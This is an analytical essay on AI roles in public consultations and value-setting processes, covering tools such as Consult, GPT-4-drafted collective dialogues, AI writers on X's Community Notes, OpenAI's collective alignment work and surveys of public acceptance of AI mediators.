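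Its first live use was a Scottish consultation on non-surgical cosmetic procedures, which drew over 2,000 responses. The UK government announced in May 2025 that Scottish officials had also reviewed every response by hand. *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* reports an F1 score of 0.76 for the tool, a measure that accounts for both missed and wrong labels. If both errors were equally common, the tool would find 76 of every 100 labels the reviewers wanted and add 24 they didn't.

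Reviewers changed nothing for 60% of responses, and their changes to the rest hardly affected how the themes ranked by frequency. The stable ranking is less reassuring for small groups, because a theme can lose many of its responses without changing rank. If the tool missed half of the 30 people with a conditional rule, their theme would still rank third, behind the two large camps. The reviewers' changes were concentrated on a few themes.

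The tool later sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry. Think Digital Partners (2025) reported that this took about two hours and cost £240, and that experts then spent 22 hours checking the output, or about 1.6 seconds per response. In Scotland the median check took 23 seconds, and at that pace 50,000 responses would take about 320 hours. Unless the 22 hours is elapsed time for several people working in parallel, the experts can't have read most of the responses.

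Consult agreed with human analysts 83% of the time, while two human teams agreed with each other only 55% of the time. The 83% may be too high if the water analysts started from the tool's labels, as the Scottish reviewers did, because people who check an existing label may accept one they wouldn't have chosen themselves. A fairer test would hide the tool's labels until the analysts had chosen their own.

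The transport department has a similar tool, which had analysed 200,000 responses by the time it was evaluated. The UK government estimates that it saves 50–70% of the cost and time of responding to a medium-sized consultation. Highways Magazine quotes the evaluation's warning that "ground truth is slippery" because experts legitimately disagree about how to code a response. It also reports a saving of 15,000 hours, but this figure assumes officials would otherwise have analysed every response rigorously by hand, which they might not have done.

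### GPT-4 writes the clauses

The collective dialogues that Enríquez and colleagues cited as an example of finding agreement also used a model for drafting. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) describes using them to produce guidelines for how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccines, and wars and conflicts. For each topic, 250 to 300 Americans answered open questions online and voted on one another's answers. The process ranked each answer by its support in the demographic group that liked it least, and GPT-4 turned the highest-ranked answers into 30 to 40 policy clauses, of which facilitators kept 7 to 15. Another 250 to 300 people commented on the revised policy, and a final group of 1,000 voted on it.

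A model also did some of the judging. Each participant voted on only a small fraction of the answers, and a model predicted the rest of the votes. GPT-4 also helped rank its own draft clauses in the list the facilitators saw, by rating how well the answer behind each clause justified it. A clause's score was this rating multiplied by the answer's support in the least favourable group, so a rating of 0.8 and support of 60% gave 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.

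In the final votes, 75% supported the medical policy, 78% the vaccine policy and 81% the one on conflicts. Support was at least 70% in every demographic group, and 72% of Republicans supported the vaccine policy, which is impressive for such a divisive topic. However, people had no rival policies to vote for, so the results show only that most of them found each policy acceptable.

Human editing didn't always make the text more popular. GPT-4's draft on medical advice mentioned "trusted sources" without defining them, so doctors suggested a ranking of sources, from medical societies' guidelines down to individual doctors' opinions. The resulting clause was clearer, but only 64% of the public supported it, one of the lowest figures in that policy.

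Konya and colleagues list the facilitators' discretion as a limitation. Facilitators discarded at least half of the clauses, chose the experts through personal contacts, and decided which comments to act on. A later related project, *Chain of Alignment* (2024), again combines public input with expert knowledge to align language models.

### AI writers on X

X's Community Notes is the largest test of letting AI draft text and people choose what to use. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and a note appears publicly only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed letting models write notes too, with only people rating them. X admitted the first AI writer on September 2, 2025.

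*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules for AI writers on Community Notes. A new AI writer must pass automatic checks on its 50 most recent notes, which test whether the links work, whether the notes are abusive, and whether a model predicts that raters will like them. After that, its daily limit depends on its hit rate, which is the share of its notes that raters find helpful minus the share they find unhelpful. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. Raters can see which notes an AI wrote.

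AI writers soon produced about half of the notes the public saw. In an early count by the Columbia Journalism Review, eight accounts wrote 5–10% of these notes each day. By May 2026, eight AI contributors were writing 50.3% of them, according to the news site Indicator, which described power shifting to "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers". But *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) found that X itself runs the six dominant AI writers, so the company that sets the rules is also the most successful drafter. In June 2026, X's own system, the Community Writer, produced 52% of the notes that raters approved.

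Raters approve AI notes more often than human notes. The R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* reports that 18.0% of AI notes reached helpful status from September 2025 to March 2026, compared with 8.9% of human notes. But people can write about any post, while AI writers choose from posts that other users have already flagged.

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its notes with human notes on the same posts. On a scale from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful), the AI notes scored about 0.10 higher among neutral and left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 higher among right-leaning ones. A smaller share of the AI notes reached helpful status (13%, against 18% of the human notes), but the AI notes usually came later and so collected fewer ratings.

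Models do much of the judging before the last step, human ratings. For each post, the Community Writer drafts several notes, has a model pick the best, and uses other models to reject notes that raters probably won't approve. In June 2026, it drafted notes for 76,787 posts from its largest feed and submitted them for 8,981, and raters approved notes on 946. Another model can delete a submitted note after three ratings if it predicts that the note won't be approved. This filtering saves volunteers' time, but it means they rate only notes that models predict they will approve.

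X trains several of these models on past ratings. The company called this "a powerful feedback loop" in its launch announcement, quoted in Engadget's *X will let AI write Community Notes*. In a value-setting process, such a loop would be circular, because it would fit each new draft to people's approval of earlier AI drafts.

AI notes may also displace human ones. Miller and colleagues describe them as an addition, and the daily number of helpful notes rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. But if the Community Writer still had its June share of 52%, all other writers combined, including other AIs, were producing only about 89 helpful notes for every 100 a year earlier. The Community Writer is usually the first to write a note on a post, and volunteers have less reason to write another if a decent one is already there.

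### When a model decides which edits to accept

In February 2026, X added Collaborative Notes, in which its model Grok drafts a note, people rate it and suggest changes, and Grok decides which suggestions to use. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) found that by early May, 1.8% of these notes had reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of ordinary AI notes and 9.0% of human ones. Each revision counts as a new note, but even counted per post, the share could be at most about 3.3%.

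The suggestions did help, since both the best and the final versions scored higher than the first drafts. The main problem seems to be a shortage of raters. The median collaborative note had five raters, compared with 23 for a human note, and only 41% of those who rated a first version returned to rate the second. The collaborative notes may also have dealt with harder material, since 76.5% of the posts had no other note.

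De and colleagues estimate that Grok accepted 37.7% of suggestions that criticised a source but only 1.2% of those that expressed a value judgment. The true rates may be a little higher, because the model that checked for changes answered "no" when in doubt. This preference is probably right for fact-checking, but the organisers of a value-setting process are asking for value judgments. A drafter that accepted corrections about medicines and ignored "adults should decide for themselves" would appear responsive while leaving out most of what the lenient camp had to say.

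### A model that reads, rewrites and tests the rules

OpenAI gave its models the widest range of tasks. In *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four model-written answers to each of several prompts and explained their choices. A reasoning model ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, the document that sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. The participants were not asked to read the Spec, and the model's rankings agreed with theirs about 80% of the time.

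OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into new rules. In the automated version, a model proposed changes to the Spec and kept those that brought the ranking model closer to people's rankings. In the other, a researcher proposed the changes and a model checked whether people's written reasons supported them. The researcher picked up points that the automated version missed, such as the value people would place on noticing indirect signs of suicidal intent. But the automated version can handle far more responses.

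The automated version is the closest of the five processes to being circular. Suppose the Spec tells the chatbot to refuse when there is "serious risk", and earlier training makes the ranking model apply this too strictly. People would then seem to disagree with the Spec when they actually disagree only with how the ranking model applies it, and the drafting model might propose a looser rule. OpenAI acknowledges that the results can change with the choice of model. It explains in a later statement that the Spec gives the company a shared framework for training. A misinterpretation could therefore affect the next model.

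OpenAI staff adopted some of the proposed changes to the Spec, postponed others and rejected the rest, partly because of risks that the participants hadn't been asked to consider. OpenAI never showed participants the final wording, so they couldn't point out a misreading. The collective dialogues did end with another public consultation, although with a different sample of people.

### Where the savings come from

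Each collective dialogue took about two weeks and cost $9,500 to $12,000, or $6 to $8 per participant. Konya and colleagues estimate that a citizens' assembly can take months and cost hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars. But their figures for the dialogues cover recruiting participants and apparently leave out facilitators' and experts' time. Much of the saving also comes from replacing long in-person meetings with short online sessions. GPT-4's drafting probably saved a few days at most, since Collective Constitutional AI did similar work by hand for 1,002 people.

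AI saves far more work when there is a lot to read, as with Consult, or many texts to write, as on X, where the Community Writer submits more than a thousand notes a day. A value-setting process usually needs only one document, so leaving the drafting to people would give up little of this saving.

These cases show that each division of tasks is feasible, but not how much the AI changed the result, because no organiser ran the same process with and without the AI. If GPT-4 had made the medical policy slightly more cautious than people wanted, 75% might still have voted for it.

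Researchers could make part of this comparison cheaply because the data from all three chatbot processes are public. They could give the 275 statements from Collective Constitutional AI to several teams of people and several models, have each write a constitution, and ask a new sample of the public to compare the results. If the human teams' texts differed from one another as much as they differed from the models' texts, AI drafting would have added little to the discretion that any drafter has. If the models' texts all leaned the same way while the human teams' texts leaned in different directions, that would be evidence that the models were steering the result.

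## Which roles the public and professional facilitators accept

An AI mediator would damage a consultation if its presence kept some people away, even if it steered nobody. In *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) tested for this effect with a survey experiment on 1,850 people who roughly matched the German adult population in age, gender, region and education.

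The researchers wrote short descriptions of 12 tasks in an online discussion, such as summarising contributions, checking facts and translating. Each participant read six chosen at random, three with the task assigned to AI and three with it assigned to humans. After each one, participants rated their interest in joining such a session from 1 to 7 and answered five questions about its likely quality, including whether they trusted the process. The AI and human versions of each description were almost identical apart from that label, so any difference in the answers comes from the label.

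When an AI did the task, interest was 0.30 points lower (about 0.15 standard deviations) and expected quality was 0.29 points lower (about 0.22 standard deviations). The share of answers showing a willingness to take part fell from 47.4% to 40.0%. These effects are modest, but at these rates, an organiser who could find 300 willing people with human moderators would find about 253 with AI moderators.

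Of the 761 people who had shown no interest in at least one of the AI versions, 45% gave distrust or fear of AI as a reason, and 13% said they preferred dealing with humans.

### Summaries, fact-checks and who stays away

People were especially reluctant to let an AI summarise what participants say, map their arguments or aggregate their opinions. They rated AI fact-checkers about as highly as human ones. This surprised Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, who consider current AI better suited to summarising than to checking facts.

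The comparison by task was exploratory, and each version of a task had only about 460 ratings. The margin of error on each difference is therefore roughly 0.26 points, nearly as large as the average penalty, so the ranking of tasks is uncertain. The fact-checking description also had the AI "summarize material", which suggests that people don't object to every AI summary. They may mind more when an AI summarizes their own contributions.

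Nearly all of the 12 tasks in the experiment are facilitation. Aggregating opinions to reflect a collective decision comes closest to judging, and none of the tasks involves drafting a group statement. The experiment therefore shows that people have reservations about AI facilitation too, but not whether they would object more to AI drafting.

The penalty varied with people's attitudes to AI but not with their attitudes to technology in general. The regression tables in the preprint by Jungherr and Rauchfleisch imply a loss of interest of about 0.46 points for someone one standard deviation more worried than average about AI's risks, and about 0.13 for someone one standard deviation less worried than average. The penalty was also smaller among people who saw more benefits in AI, or who thought an AI could have a personality or a sense of humour.

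This pattern is awkward for a process that sets rules for AI, because people who worry about AI probably also want a more cautious chatbot. Suppose the public is evenly divided between the lenient and strict views, and 50% of the lenient people accept an invitation but only 40% of the strict ones do. A consultation of 300 would then have 167 lenient participants and 133 strict ones, so using the AI would have shifted the result toward the lenient view before any translation began.

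Organisers could reduce this effect by recruiting for a balance of attitudes to AI, as they already do for age and region. Collective Constitutional AI screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, which probably made its sample less balanced in those attitudes.

### Advice, a share of the vote and full control

Surveys about politics find a fairly consistent preference for AI that helps people decide over AI that decides for them. In November 2024, Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2025), in *Democracy by algorithm?*, asked people in the UK and Japan to rate two uses of AI from 1 (no support at all) to 5 (complete support):

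| Use of AI | UK (990 people) | Japan (2,117 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Helping members of parliament make better decisions | 2.12 | 2.48 |
| Making decisions instead of politicians | 1.40 | 2.21 |

Support was 0.72 points lower for AI deciding than for AI helping in the UK, but only 0.27 points lower in Japan. Even AI help scored below the midpoint in both countries, and almost half of the British respondents gave it the lowest rating. British graduates were more supportive of AI help and less supportive of AI decisions than other British respondents.

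*How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence in public sector decisions?* likewise found, in three UK studies, that people want AI to advise human decision-makers and to have considerably less weight than politicians, citizens or experts. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which more than 60% of respondents would approve of giving AI 25% of the weight in a decision and politicians 75%. It also cites a candidate called AI Mayor, who received only 516 votes in a 2022 election, as a reason to doubt that people would do in practice what they accept in theory.

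The Collective Intelligence Project, which ran the 2023 constitution process with Anthropic, asked about more roles in the ninth round of its Global Dialogues. The 1,103 participants came from 69 countries, but they were mostly young, urban and at ease online:

| Role for AI in community decisions | Share in favour |
|---|---|
| Helping people understand the issues while they decide | 49.7% |
| Finding common ground whenever it might be useful | 38.0% |
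| Writing a person's arguments for her | 30.6% |
| Representing a person's arguments | 26.6% |
| Finding common ground that becomes the basis for new rules | 13.5% |
| Attending a meeting in a person's place | 9.5% |
| Deciding on people's behalf | 3.7% |

These figures come from several questions, so small differences mean little. The first and last are from a question about what people would like most, so some who chose an AI that helps might also have tolerated one that decides. But the drop from 38.0% to 13.5% is large. Many people seem happy for an AI to look for agreement as long as nobody turns its findings directly into a rule. Even when asked to assume that AI decides more accurately than humans, 65.8% of respondents said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under.

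In the Global Dialogue, 77.2% said they would be more likely to join in if an AI gave them a personal report explaining what a community decision would mean for their household. This seems to contradict the German experiment, but the two studies used different samples and comparisons. The German respondents compared an AI with a person doing the same job, whereas the implied alternative in the Global Dialogue was no report at all. Organisers who can't afford human facilitators for 30 rooms face a choice closer to the one in the Global Dialogue.

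Acceptance also depends on who would otherwise decide. In the summer of 2024, *Ad Machina* surveyed about 2,500 Americans on whether an AI should set the Federal Reserve's interest rate. Presidents of both parties had appointed the Fed's chair, Jerome Powell, so the survey could truthfully mention either appointment. Respondents were more likely to support handing the decision to an AI when told that a president from the other party had appointed him. Among people whose view of Powell's allegiance changed because of this information, support rose by more than 45%.

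By the same logic, people who distrust a developer's staff might prefer that an AI write the rules for the developer's chatbot. Their distrust would be a poor reason to prefer the AI if the same developer had trained it.

### What facilitators would hand over

Professional facilitators know the work better than the public does, but they have an interest in remaining necessary, since an AI could take some of that work from them. *Facilitation in the AI Era* (Beacock and Saltz, 2025) reports on interviews with 22 facilitators across six continents, including peace mediators, organisers of public deliberation and corporate facilitators. Several of them helped write the report. The researchers ran the study at Jigsaw, an incubator within Google that builds technology for public debate, and Google has an interest in finding uses for AI. The report does not give the number of facilitators who held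 each view.

Many of the facilitators would let a model sort large amounts of public input, which they described as a game changer. They also wanted translation that handles sensitive local terms well, briefing material in forms other than long documents, and live summaries of discussions. Several wanted help with the final report, which is slow and expensive to produce.

They were much less keen to hand over the design of the process, which they consider most of the job, or the slow work of reaching agreement. They said saving time isn't always useful, because people become committed to a result by listening, changing their minds and compromising. One facilitator said that something is lost "when people don't have the shared experience of finding it". Enríquez and colleagues gave a similar reason for letting AI find agreement but not write it.

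Some of the facilitators' skills differ from what a model does by default. They sometimes keep a group from deciding too quickly, or let it forget an earlier quarrel that a system with perfect recall might bring up again. They also warned that showing participants live summaries could bias reactions or steer the outcome. The charity experiment gives some support to this worry, since its recaps may have affected where the money went.

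During the interviews, the researchers showed facilitators rough ideas for products. One, the "Common Ground Finder", would write round after round of summaries until a group agreed, much like the Habermas Machine. Another, the "Policy Synthesizer", would turn public input into recommendations. Neither is among the five opportunities that Beacock and Saltz recommend. Facilitators may have disliked AI drafting, or the ideas may have been left out because the researchers were looking for untapped opportunities and other teams had already built systems that search for consensus.

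The facilitators' wish for help with reports suggests that they don't object to all drafting. They would use AI drafting once the group has finished, when the text should only record what people agreed. Waiting until then gives little protection in a value-setting process, because the final text is the rule. If the 300 agreed that the chatbot should be careful when others could get hurt, a report could word this as "refuse whenever there is any risk to others", and the developer would train on the stricter wording.

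### Who has the last word

Acceptance only loosely follows the line between facilitation and drafting or judging. Germans were put off by AI summaries and argument maps, which the strict form of the restriction mostly allows. Facilitators wanted AI help writing the final report, which the strict form would forbid if the report contained the rule.

Whether people make the final decision is a better predictor of acceptance. This fits the surveys on parliaments and the Global Dialogue, where at least 45% of every demographic group agreed that humans should decide because they are the ones affected. It also fits *Exploring citizens' stances on AI in public services*, in which researchers showed 20 people a prototype of an AI-supported welfare service. Participants were generally positive, partly because humans stayed involved and the service was open about its data and reasoning. They also trusted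 their government, so people elsewhere might have reacted differently.

If this is right, the public should more easily accept the looser form of the restriction, in which an AI drafts and people amend and choose, than an AI that picks the winning text, but none of these surveys asked people to compare the two. A human vote may also reassure people more than it protects them. In the example of the take-it-or-leave-it draft, the 300 made the final decision and voted for a 7.9 even though the median person wanted a 5.

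### Why a popular role can still be circular

Acceptance matters for legitimacy because a consultation represents the public only if people are willing to join it, and those who lose need a reason to respect the result. But people can accept an AI doing a task without being able to see how it affects the outcome. Participants in the charity experiment preferred having a facilitator, although it may have steered money away from one of the charities. Conversely, someone who dislikes AI might object to software that only counts how often each person has spoken.

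An AI's influence can differ greatly from its formal power. If an AI given 25% of the vote also had a 25% share of the result, k, the earlier formula with a slant of 5 points would put the long-run drift at about 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. A drafter with no vote could have a much larger k, so people who insist that an AI should only advise may be accepting more influence than those who would give it a quarter of the vote.

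Acceptance of AI mediators could grow even as circularity gets worse. In the German experiment, people who used AI more often were slightly less put off by it. They may already have liked AI, but if regular use makes people more comfortable with it, approval could rise with each generation of models without any change in the slant.

### Before and after people have tried it

The German respondents read about an AI facilitator but did not use one. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (Sharoff, 2026) contrasts their answers with those of participants in the Habermas Machine experiment, who preferred the AI's statements to ones written by human mediators. People may well like an AI more after trying it.

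Jungherr and Rauchfleisch note, however, that such experiments require or pay people to take part, while real consultations depend on volunteers. Both findings can be true. At the German rates, for every 100 people who would join a session with human moderators, about 84 would join one with AI, and most of them might enjoy it. A satisfaction survey of those who joined would make the AI look successful because it would leave out the other 16.

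The real loss could also be smaller. In the German survey, income and having young children made no difference to people's interest in taking part, but both would probably affect who turned up on a Saturday morning, so stated interest is an imperfect guide to attendance. People might also see the AI as a minor detail if the invitation mentions a fee and an interesting topic. Organisers could test this by sending real invitations, half naming an AI facilitator and half a human one, and counting how many people from each group come.

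Researchers could test acceptance after use with the method of *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026). In that experiment, people voted on proposals such as a $30 minimum wage, some after giving their views in an interview with an AI. All participants then saw a simulated decision that went against their own vote, and said whether they trusted it and would abide by it. This is a harder test than asking people whether they liked the facilitator, because people easily approve of a process that gave them what they wanted.

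None of these surveys told people that the developer would train the mediator's successors on the resulting text. A new survey could describe the same AI drafter to two groups and mention this training to only one of them. With about 700 people in each group, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in willingness as large as the one in Germany.
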